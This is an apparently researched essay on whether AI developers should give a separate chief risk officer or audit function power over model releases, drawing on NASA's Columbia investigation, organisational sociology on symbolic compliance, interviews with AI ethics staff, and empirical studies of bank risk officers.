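Auditing takes time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers can also find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

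The pace of releases is another difficulty. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an auditor who visits once a year would find about three new models, most of them already in use. Audits of models also go out of date quickly, as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of governance stay current longer and cost less. They cover matters such as who approves a release, when staff must escalate a concern, and who can override a rule.

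A governance audit could help an AI risk executive in a dispute, although it can't establish that a model is safe. If the chief executive had overridden the risk executive's objection, or had quietly stopped asking for their opinion, the auditors could tell the board.

### What experts recommended in 2023, and what companies have adopted

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Fifty-one replied in April and May 2023, about half of them from such companies. The companies should have an internal audit team, according to 86% of the respondents. Fewer people answered the optional questions, in which 81% of 37 supported a board risk committee and 79% of 38 supported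 a chief risk officer (CRO).

These figures are less impressive than they sound. The survey listed 50 practices, and on average 85% of respondents agreed with each one, so support for a CRO was slightly below average. For testing for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit models, 98% of respondents agreed with each. The statements were also abstract. The CRO statement described a senior executive responsible for risk management, with no mention of whether that person could block a release.

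At the time, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the leading companies had any of the three. Schuett had earlier noted, however, that large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet had internal auditors, who often neglected AI's risks to society. Companies have since filled part of this gap. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a board committee with a risk remit, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) does part of a CRO's job. Internal audit has lagged. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that developers paid for outside tests of particular capabilities and for security certificates, but saw little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

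The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, comes close to Schuett's design. Under the version in *AI Act Documents*, a company is presumed to have divided responsibility properly if it makes four assignments:

- A board committee oversees the management of severe risks.
- Executives who run research or product development manage those risks.
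- At least one other executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit, or someone equivalent, assures the board that the arrangements are adequate.

Signatories also promise these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A risk office needs computing power to run its own tests on a large model. But a signature does not prove that a company has filled the posts, and the Code lets companies meet the commitment in other ways.

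In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a self-regulatory plan based on internal controls and independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. External auditors are harder for managers to influence than internal ones, but Schuett warns that they may lack context and that companies may not want to show them sensitive research.

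### The case for leaving risk with the builders

People who favor leaving safety with the builders argue first that the builders know more about the model. The people who trained it know which results looked odd, which shortcuts they took and which tests they never ran. A separate office learns most of this from documents the builders write.

A separate office can also change how builders behave, because a researcher who finds a fault may report it to the risk office and consider the matter closed. The fault may then go unfixed if the office doesn't know how to fix it or has no power to make anyone else do so. People made this argument when OpenAI reportedly dispersed its preparedness work among its research teams. If the researcher had to answer for the fault, they would still be responsible for it after reporting it.

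Warren Buffett, who ran the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway for about six decades, applied similar reasoning to chief executives. In a letter reprinted by The Felder Report, he wrote that "a CEO must not delegate risk control". He personally started and monitored almost all of Berkshire's derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else and which can produce enormous losses. If Berkshire ever got into trouble, he wrote, it would be his own fault, not the result of a misjudgment by a risk committee or CRO.

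Buffett was still making the argument at 92, when he wrote that Berkshire's chief executive would always be its chief risk officer, according to AgWeb's *Warren Buffett’s 6 Pieces of Advice for Business CEOs*. Greg Abel became chief executive in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so by Buffett's rule he is now also the chief risk officer.

The argument is that a chief executive who keeps responsibility for risk should be more careful before a release, because they can't blame anyone else afterward. With a chief risk officer in place, the chief executive can approve a reckless release and later point out that the risk officer did not object.

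Buffett had advantages that the head of an AI company lacks. He could read each contract and estimate how much Berkshire might lose, but no chief executive can personally check every test of a frontier model. He also owned a large part of Berkshire, so he would have lost a lot of money in a disaster, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. And if a chief executive who controls risk alone misjudges it, nobody else is responsible for catching the mistake.

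Buffett's principle is compatible with a risk office, because a chief executive can hire people to look for danger and still accept the blame for missing it. But it rules out a chief risk officer who makes the final decision on risk instead of the chief executive.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA had separate safety staff when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could do little analysis of their own, which made it hard for them to challenge the programme's managers.

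After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the Rogers Commission described a "silent safety" system at NASA that budget cuts had left short of people, independence and authority. Because of that warning, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. It found that the shuttle programme's safety culture was again in poor condition. Warwick, reporting on the board's findings, wrote that cost and schedule had been taking priority over safety.

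Both sides can use this case. Engineers close to the shuttle raised the alarm and the safety staff did not, which supports those who trust the builders' knowledge. But the engineers worked within a programme whose managers had a schedule to keep, and they could not make those managers act. The accident is also a poor test of an independent safety office, because NASA's nominally separate safety staff depended on the programme.

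The board recommended that an independent technical authority control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. By NASA's account, the authority would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, told Warwick that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins". Under the recommendation, programme managers would still run the shuttle but could no longer waive safety requirements themselves.

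The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked for a detailed plan for the independent technical authority it had recommended before the shuttle flew again, and annual reports afterwards. It predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes. A 2004 NASA plan described a new Engineering and Safety Center that was already doing independent tests and analysis across the agency. NASA also gave its chief engineer's office technical authority over the programmes.

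In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would put pressure on later flights before the shuttle retired. The two officials accepted his decision. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, and NASA lost no more crews before the last shuttle flight in 2011.

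One safe flight does not show that Griffin was right, since a launch with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster would usually end well. But independence had helped the objections reach the top of the agency. The engineers' concerns had stalled below that level in 2003, whereas in 2006 the objectors spoke openly, and Griffin, as head of NASA, had to overrule them and take responsibility. They still could not stop the launch, and he overruled them partly because of the schedule.

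### Who decides when they disagree

The two designs are largely compatible. Builders can manage the risk and run the first tests, a separate office can repeat the most important ones, and auditors can check the work of both groups. The chief executive can remain answerable for the result, as Buffett wanted.

The conflict appears when the AI risk executive wants to delay a model's release by six weeks and the head of research wants to release it now. If responsibility lies with the builders, the head of research or the chief executive listens to the objection and then decides. A separate office with real power could block the release. The three lines model does not settle who should decide, because the second line's job is to support, monitor and challenge. Schuett places lawyers in the first line if they make compliance decisions themselves, and in the second only if they advise. By the same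 reasoning, a risk executive with a veto would take on some of the builders' responsibility and become a less detached critic. The EU Code's division of responsibilities also does not specify who has the final say.

The Columbia board proposed dividing the decisions. In an AI company divided this way, the head of research would decide how to build a model and when to propose its release. The risk executive would decide whether the model met the company's written safety requirements and whether to grant a waiver if it did not. The head of research could release the model without a waiver only if those requirements did not cover the failed tests.

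A lot would then depend on who writes the requirements. A chief executive who could change them just before a release would not need a waiver. AI companies would also have more disputes than NASA that no requirement covers, because NASA could draw on decades of engineering experience, while AI developers are still working out what to test.

Who should decide may depend on whether the company can undo a mistake. If it runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it before much harm is done, there is a reasonable case for letting the builders decide and correct their errors. If it publishes the model's weights, Schuett notes, it can't take them back. A six-week delay is then minor compared with the harm it would prevent if the risk executive is right, and the company can still release the model if the executive is wrong.

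## The argument that risk offices are largely symbolic

Sceptics regard most risk offices as symbolic compliance and expect that people will often not follow the rules about who decides on a release. Sociologists developed this argument by studying schools, employers and accountants, decades before anyone trained a large AI model. They disagreed about why an office becomes disconnected from the work around it, so their theories lead to different expectations about an AI risk executive.

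### Offices kept apart from daily work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations have many departments and programmes that seem to have little effect on daily work because society expects them. People come to share ideas about what a proper hospital or company has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. In their account, an organisation that adopts these things gains trust and money, and is more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work.

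The adopted rules are general, but the work is full of particular cases, so following the rules closely interferes with the work. Strict inspection would also document the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore let the work diverge from the formal structure, which they called decoupling. Managers inspect little, keep goals vague and leave staff to settle conflicts informally. A hospital, for example, tracks the patients it treats but pays less attention to how many it cures. Trustees and accrediting bodies usually accept this, because taking credentials at face value is easier than checking.

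Meyer and Rowan thought that most people in organisations with symbolic structures act in good faith, and that their confidence in one another keeps the work running. An AI risk office could therefore be symbolic even if its executive is sincere and works hard.

The theory should apply well to AI developers, because Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces, and nobody can yet measure how safe a model is. It predicts that companies' formal arrangements will look alike while their practices differ. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve published policies it compared, which fits the prediction about formal arrangements but is not evidence of how practices differ. The theory also predicts that a company will report how many tests its risk office ran, but not how many releases those tests changed, and that if the risk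 executive asks to delay a release by six weeks, the company will settle the matter in private conversation rather than through its published procedure.

### Vague law and the courts that interpret it

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, explained how the law can come to reward such offices. Her main case was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination in American workplaces without specifying what employers had to do. According to *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of her book *Working Law*, executives knew little about what the law required. The personnel managers and diversity consultants who advised them exaggerated the danger of lawsuits to sell them complaint procedures, training and written policies. When employees sued, company lawyers offered these measures as evidence of good intentions.

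Judges at first mentioned complaint procedures only occasionally. Later they treated them as relevant, and in two 1998 decisions the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence in some harassment cases. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the companies a law was meant to control had helped define what obeying it meant.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They deferred most when the people suing had little power and when the legal question depended on something about the company that no one could observe.

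Both conditions could easily hold in a lawsuit against an AI developer. A court would struggle to observe how carefully a company had weighed a risk before a release, and the people harmed might have far less money than the company. Under Edelman's theory, the developer's lawyers would point to the risk executive, the safety framework and the auditors, and a judge might accept them without asking whether the executive had objected. The presumption in the European Union's Code of Practice carries a similar danger, although a regulator could check whether the people assigned to each duty had the resources they were promised.

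Edelman's court data show that judges trusted these structures more than they should have, but not that every structure was useless. Dobbin accepts that symbolic measures sometimes widen opportunity, but thinks companies keep them because they work in court. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book, argues that the result is not always harmful when managers reshape a law to suit their own purposes. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions a symbolic structure might become effective, which is the more useful question for a company that already has a risk office.

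### Protecting the company from blame

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, thought that risk managers did plenty of work but increasingly focused on the wrong risk. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) distinguishes primary risk, such as the risk that a company's accounts are badly wrong, from secondary risk, such as the risk that its auditors will lose money or their reputation over those accounts. Power argued that organisations had shifted their attention towards secondary risk since the mid-1990s.

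This can happen without cynicism. When every failure sets off a search for someone to blame, professionals have good reason to keep records that will defend them later. Power's examples include university references, which became blander and less informative as their writers grew cautious. People end up producing a lot of documentation that avoids clear opinions, because a clear opinion can turn out to be wrong.

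Power also observed that risk management had once been a back-office job that included vetoing transactions, whereas the new chief risk officers promoted it throughout the company's culture. This brought them closer to business strategy but left them with less power to say no. After the financial crisis, Power added in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that company-wide risk management had followed a "logic of the audit trail" and had failed to address how closely institutions depended on one another.

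On this argument, an AI risk executive would be less likely to sit idle than to focus too much on harms that could be publicly linked to the company. The office would work hard to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, because news reports of the insults would name the company. It would work less hard on a model that gave thousands of fraudsters a little help each, because few victims could trace their losses to it. In the dispute over the six-week delay, the risk executive and the chief executive would each put their position carefully in writing to protect themselves, and the company would still release the model.

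Power acknowledged the objection that if a company's main asset is its reputation, protecting that reputation is a sensible way to manage its real risks. A frontier developer whose model caused a disaster would lose customers and invite tougher laws, so concern for its reputation might make it more careful about the harms that matter most. But this works only if people would learn that its model was responsible. Concern for reputation also gives the company a reason to avoid finding out about a danger, since a written warning is embarrassing if it becomes public.

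### What AI ethics staff told interviewers

Researchers have interviewed many of the people technology companies hired to make AI fairer and safer. The interviews mostly support the sceptics, although they date from an earlier period and were with staff well below executive rank.

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) talked to "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, their term for people whose employers had made them responsible for ethics, much as a manager might be responsible for a product. They found that these people's commitment to ethics was in tension with the industry's older commitments to meritocracy, technical solutions and the market, and risked being absorbed into them. If ethics owners can propose only what engineers can build and customers will pay for, they have to leave out many possible responses to ethical problems.

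In 2021 Bogdana Rakova and colleagues published a larger study, based on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. They described companies where no one was clearly accountable for decisions about responsible AI, and which addressed problems haphazardly, usually in reaction to events. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into products, and reported that policies, practices and outcomes had become decoupled in Meyer and Rowan's sense. Companies organised their work around launches, rewarded what they could measure, and reorganised frequently, which broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised concerns therefore did so largely at their own risk, which was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

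*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) looked most closely at whether this work changed products. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 engineers, product managers, researchers and others who worked on AI ethics in the United States. They came from eight companies, five selling mainly to businesses and three running social media platforms. Most were full-time employees, and a few were contractors or volunteers.

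These staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix can remove a feature or delay a launch. One team got a fairness measure built into the system that engineers used to compare versions of a product, but could not make anyone act on the results. An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before the release date was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, and Meyer and Rowan would have expected this gap between formal policy and practice.

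In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but accepted more conservative settings elsewhere. Several people working on generative AI said that people inside the company knew before release about problems that later dominated the news, and that nobody had made fixing them a priority.

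Ethics staff could persuade product teams by arguing that the law required a change, that the change would improve the product, or that the company was already in a public crisis. Legal arguments worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. Without one of these arguments, ethics staff had little hope of succeeding. A product manager who worked on fairness said the work was virtually impossible to get done when no legal risk was in sight and fairness would clearly hurt the product. Some teams had moved so much of their effort to legal compliance that they neglected subjects such as explaining a system's decisions to its users.

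Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product a company can release. Law gave staff influence but narrowed their work to what the law covered, as Edelman's theory would have predicted. Staff gained the most freedom when the company's reputation was in danger, which fits Power's theory.

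At the companies with mature procedures, however, reviewers had to approve a product at several stages, and teams had to make essential changes before release. Some senior leaders there read the documentation closely enough to question whether a team had picked flattering data. Many of the staff also did not want the final say, and saw their job as informing product managers, who had to consider cost and usefulness as well.

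The study's limits favour the sceptics. Ethics staff described disputes they had often lost, but the researchers did not interview the product managers who had overruled them, some of whom may have been right. The researchers also did not watch any decisions being made. The interviews are becoming dated, too. Several participants lost their jobs before or after speaking to Ahlawat, and the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 removed some of the kinds of team that all these studies describe. None of the studies covers an executive who must approve a release, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must. In 2026 Kroll and colleagues still listed safety reviews without a veto among the ways AI organisations repeat the mistakes behind older disasters, but they drew on existing research rather than new fieldwork inside companies.

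### The dispute over chief privacy officers

Privacy staff have had longer to gain influence, and scholars disagree about whether they did. *Privacy on the Ground*, a 2015 book by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, reports on interviews with chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Some of these officers took part in decisions about strategy and product design, and set up internal audits and dedicated engineering teams.

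Bamberger and Mulligan thought that vague law had helped privacy officers. The US Federal Trade Commission punished unfair and deceptive treatment of consumers without publishing a complete list of what counted, so companies needed someone who could judge what the regulator and the public would accept next. Edelman also started from vague law, but she expected it to produce symbolic offices. The difference is probably due to who was applying the law. A written policy can satisfy a judge who sees one dispute years later, but it is less likely to satisfy a regulator that keeps watching an industry and changing its demands.

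Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, interviewed people lower in company hierarchies, including the engineers who designed products. He found that many thought about privacy narrowly, if at all, and that the ambitions of senior privacy officers had barely reached them. In later work, summarised by Ahlawat and colleagues, he argued that companies limit privacy staff's contact with product teams and reward them for producing documents. As a result, he wrote, their work "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests". He gave the example of European law, which lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but barely describes what those are, so the company's own professionals get the first chance to define them.

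The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the scholars asked different people. Leading officers are the most likely to have influence, but they may also overestimate how many people their instructions reach. Engineers may not know that a privacy officer stopped a bad idea before it reached them. Still, Waldman's evidence comes from the people who made the products, so it is a better guide to whether the products changed. To judge an AI risk executive's influence, an outsider would have to ask the researchers who train the models, not only the executive, what has changed.

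### When making someone responsible worked

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from the field Edelman studied. In 2006 the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly published a study of 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined the workforce figures that employers had to report to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace adopted its diversity programmes. They could therefore see whether the make-up of management changed after a programme began, without relying on anyone's account of its effects.

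Training meant to reduce managers' bias was among the least effective measures for diversifying management. The broadest gains followed when a company made someone responsible for results, by appointing full-time diversity staff, setting up a committee or writing a plan with goals. After a workplace appointed full-time staff, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by a little over a tenth, with similar increases for black women and black men. For example, if white women held 10% of management jobs before the appointment, they would hold about 11% after it. Training also worked better in workplaces where someone was responsible for diversity.

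These effects are modest, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that such posts are only for show. Dobbin, who helped conduct the study, also found Edelman's evidence of symbolic compliance overwhelming. Both findings can be true if companies adopt many measures for appearances and a few of them work anyway, particularly those that give one person a reason to keep asking about the numbers.

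The comparison with diversity managers gives only limited support to AI risk executives. A diversity manager could count the company's managers every year and show the chief executive whether diversity was improving, but a risk office can't count the disasters it has prevented. Companies that hired diversity staff may also have been trying harder in other ways. Some programmes worked better at employers that had to meet federal affirmative action rules, so part of the effect may have come from outside pressure. A post created to restrain a company can also have the opposite result. Another study that Dobbin co-wrote found that banks with chief risk officers bought more risky derivatives.

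### Signs of a working office

Job titles, staff numbers and the length of a safety report are poor evidence, because a company that wanted only the appearance of safety would provide all of them. Actions that require the company to give something up are better evidence.

The most direct sign that a risk office is more than symbolic is that it changes releases. A single release is weak evidence, because even an effective office should leave most releases alone. Suppose a working office changes one release in five and a symbolic office changes one in fifty. The chance of ten unchanged releases in a row is then about 11% for the working office and 82% for the symbolic one, so a long run of unchanged releases should worry an outsider. Builders who expect an objection may fix the problem first, which would hide some of the office's influence. A record of the builders' plans from before the office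 became involved would help reveal it.

Another sign that a risk office is symbolic is that it lacks access to what it is supposed to judge. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had no access to a version of the product that behaved as it would for customers, and had to write programs to collect the data from outside. Another said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. An AI risk executive needs to see the finished model and the failed tests before anyone announces a launch date. A budget cut after the office raises an objection suggests that the company wants fewer objections.

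How the company responds to bad results also matters. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test in which Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could greatly reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. An AI company would be doing something similar if it raised a danger threshold just after a model crossed it, unless it could give a reason it would have accepted before the test.

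Disagreements should leave a written record, and overruling the office should be unpleasant. Kroll and colleagues find an example to follow in the teams that keep large websites running. These teams agree with management in advance how much a service may fail in a given period. Once the service reaches that limit, the company holds back new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but they must then explain why in a written review. The team can point to the agreement instead of having to win the argument each time. This works partly because companies lose money when their websites fail, so they already want them to be reliable. A company that released a dangerous AI model might not bear most of the harm, and its leaders would have less reason to make such an agreement or keep it.

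The role of official critic can be as symbolic as any other office. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was only a procedure. In their view, critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. If a risk executive's recorded objections were all minor, or the company always resolved them by the launch date, that would suggest the executive had learned which objections to avoid.

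A risk office faces its hardest test when a model that customers want poses a danger that the law does not mention and the press has not noticed. The ethics staff of 2023 said they almost always lost in such cases. If an AI risk executive can show that the company delayed or restricted even a few releases because of such dangers, and that the chief executive's original objections are on file, it would be difficult to call the office symbolic.

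## Whether companies with risk executives take less risk

Outsiders rarely see the arguments between a risk executive and a chief executive, so researchers have mostly judged risk offices by their results. They compare companies that have a risk executive with companies that don't, or the same company before and after it created the post. Listed banks suit this work because they publish detailed accounts, disclose what they pay their top executives and have daily share prices.

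The leading studies of American banks have mixed results. One linked strong risk offices to smaller losses. Another found that banks became no safer when the law made them appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) or set up a risk committee. A third found that banks with a CRO held more of the riskiest derivatives.

### Scoring the strength of a risk office

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, wanted to measure how much a bank's risk office mattered inside the bank, as well as whether it had one. They read the annual reports and shareholder filings of 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these held 78% of the assets of the American banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded six things:

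- whether the company had a CRO, or someone equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person ranked as an executive officer
- whether that person was among the company's five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board committee overseeing risk had experience in banking or finance
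- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six measures into a single score, the Risk Management Index, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in the measures as possible, so they did not have to decide that, say, rank matters twice as much as meetings.

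Pay was the hardest item to measure, because companies had to disclose it only for their five highest-paid executives. If the CRO was not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest. If a bank had no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay or, if that was unavailable, the same assumed figure. These substitutions made weak risk offices look stronger than they were, which should have made it harder to find a link between strong offices and low risk.

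Many banks had a chief risk officer (CRO) with little standing. Counting each bank once for every year, 81% had a CRO or equivalent, but only 40% gave that person executive rank and 21% had them among the five highest paid. In 69% of cases, no independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in finance.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by averaging the losses on each bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in each year, roughly a dozen days. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on such a day.

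Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and higher share returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks, had about 11% less tail risk.

Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same gap was associated with 5% less tail risk when Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks with each other, and 13% less when they compared each bank with itself in other years. For the average bank, a reduction of that size would lower the loss on a very bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. This is a useful reduction, but a bank with a strong risk office could still lose a lot of money.

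Shareholders seem to have valued strong risk offices only during the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between a bank's score and its share returns in other years, so a CRO asking for a bigger budget in 2004 could not have cited a higher share price as support.

In a 2010 draft of their study, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk offices held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis and traded fewer derivatives. In the final version, the link with mortgage securities was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many of them. They also found no significant link with derivatives trading in the crisis years. The study is still good evidence that banks with strong risk offices lost less, but it doesn't show that those offices kept their banks out of the investments that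 caused the trouble.

A study of mortgage lenders that Ellul and Yerramilli cite gives more direct evidence. Benjamin Keys and colleagues measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. Borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders where that share was high.

### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

All these comparisons suffer from self-selection, because banks chose how strong to make their risk offices. A cautious bank may appoint a powerful CRO and also make safer loans, in which case the CRO might have had no effect on the lending. But a bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a good CRO, and those risks would make the CRO look less effective than they are.

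There is some evidence that risky companies seek protection. Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg studied 26 American companies that had announced they were appointing a chief risk officer (CRO). Their results suggested that a new CRO might be a sign of weakness, according to *CROs mean more debt, says study*. Ellul and Yerramilli likewise found stronger risk offices at banks that had thinner capital cushions or paid their chief executives in ways that rewarded volatility.

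They also found evidence that a bank's culture mattered. In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and many banks suffered large, unexpected losses. If banks chose their risk offices to suit the dangers they faced, the worst-hit banks should have strengthened theirs most. Risk offices became stronger across the industry after 1999, but the worst-hit banks improved theirs no more than the others did, and their offices remained weaker for the next decade. Other researchers found that the financial institutions that did worst in 1998 were again among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008. Some banks seem to have kept their appetite for risk even after heavy losses.

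Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the effect of a bank's risk office from the effect of its culture in three ways. First, they compared each bank with itself over time. An unchanging culture can't explain why a bank had less tail risk in the years after its risk office grew stronger.

But cultures change, and a new chief executive might appoint a strong CRO and sell off risky investments in the same year. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrument, which is something that affects the strength of a bank's risk office but should have no other effect on its risk. They chose the average improvement in risk offices between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. A bank whose peers had strengthened their offices tended to have a stronger one itself in later years, whatever its own chief executive felt about risk. The part of the index that they could predict from peers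 was still associated with lower tail risk from 2001 to 2010.

The link between a bank's current risk office and its current risk remained under the third method, which allowed for the possibility that past losses had shaped both.

The instrument is the most persuasive of the three, but it depends on an assumption nobody can fully check. Banks of similar size have similar competitors and get similar attention from supervisors, so whatever led a bank's peers to strengthen their risk offices may also have led the bank to take less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli thought both that strong risk offices restrained banks and that cautious banks chose strong offices. They concluded only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result.

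It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the CRO. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board committee, the committee accounted for most of the reduction in bad loans and tail risk during the crisis, while the CRO's pay was mainly linked to higher profits. Over the longer period, only the CRO's pay was linked to lower tail risk in comparisons between banks, and neither part had a significant link when each bank was compared with itself over time. A powerful CRO and a capable committee may work best together, since directors can make better use of an objection they understand, and the data are consistent with this but do not prove it.

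### When the law required a risk office

Assigning risk officers to banks at random would eliminate self-selection. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in July 2010 in response to the crisis, led to something a little like this. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to have a CRO. Some banks already complied, and others had to change.

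Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used this difference in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*. They followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and measured risk mainly by how much each bank's share price moved from day to day. Of the 52 banks above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed and when regulators checked their size in 2014, 38 already had a risk committee that met the main requirements and 14 did not. Of the 23 banks above $50 billion on both dates, 19 already had a CRO and four had to appoint one.

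For each requirement, Balasubramanyan and colleagues asked whether risk fell more at banks that had to change than at banks that already complied, a method called difference-in-differences. The rest of Dodd-Frank, including new stress tests and limits on trading, applied to both groups. If it affected them equally, its effects should cancel out.

Becoming subject to the risk committee rule made no detectable difference. At the four banks that had to appoint a CRO, share prices ended up more volatile than the comparison predicted, by about 23% of the typical volatility in the study. But volatility fell after the crisis both at these banks and at those that already had a CRO, so the result doesn't mean that the four banks became riskier than before. Suppose volatility fell from 4% to 2% at banks that already had a CRO, and from 3% to 2% at banks that had to appoint one. The second group's volatility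 fell by one percentage point less, so the estimated effect of appointing a CRO would be a one-point increase in risk, even though volatility fell in both groups.

Something like this probably happened. Risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had risk offices, so it had further to fall afterward. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent effect of appointing a CRO was no longer significant. Four banks are too few to conclude much from in any case.

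They then compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be mostly alike except for having to follow the rule. Risk did not change noticeably at the threshold. They could not do the same for CROs, because only three usable banks were close enough to $50 billion.

A later version of the study added data up to 2018 and a measure of bad loans. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports the results of 120 versions of the tests. The requirement was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them and significantly higher risk in 14%, and had no significant effect in 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in that many tests, so the conclusion of no effect seems fair.

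The average bank used the word "risk" 170 times in its main annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. But the increase was unrelated to the requirement to create the new risk posts and committees, according to Drexel LeBow, the business school where one of the researchers works.

This is the best evidence sceptics have from banking, but it has limits. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted anyone with "risk" in their title as a CRO. They could not tell from public filings whether the new officers had the right experience or whether the banks listened to them. Their results concern banks that adopted these arrangements only when the law required it, and some of those banks may have had good reasons for not doing so earlier.

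### Banks that chose a risk committee

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, a more recent study, looked separately at banks that had set up a risk committee voluntarily before Dodd-Frank and banks that did so because of the law. The voluntary group took less risk afterwards, especially if the committee's members knew about risk, but the other group did not.

The evidence on bank risk committees is mixed. After banks voluntarily set up a risk committee, their shares lost less on the worst days but moved more on ordinary ones. Among these banks, those whose committees had more expertise had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. But among the large banks that existed before the financial crisis, those with a risk committee in 2006 did no better in 2007 and 2008 than those without. In an earlier study of financial institutions that voluntarily formed risk committees between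 1994 and 2008, Chris Hines and Gary Peters concluded that the effect was largely symbolic. A company's willingness to set up a risk office is therefore an encouraging sign, but far from a guarantee that it will take less risk.

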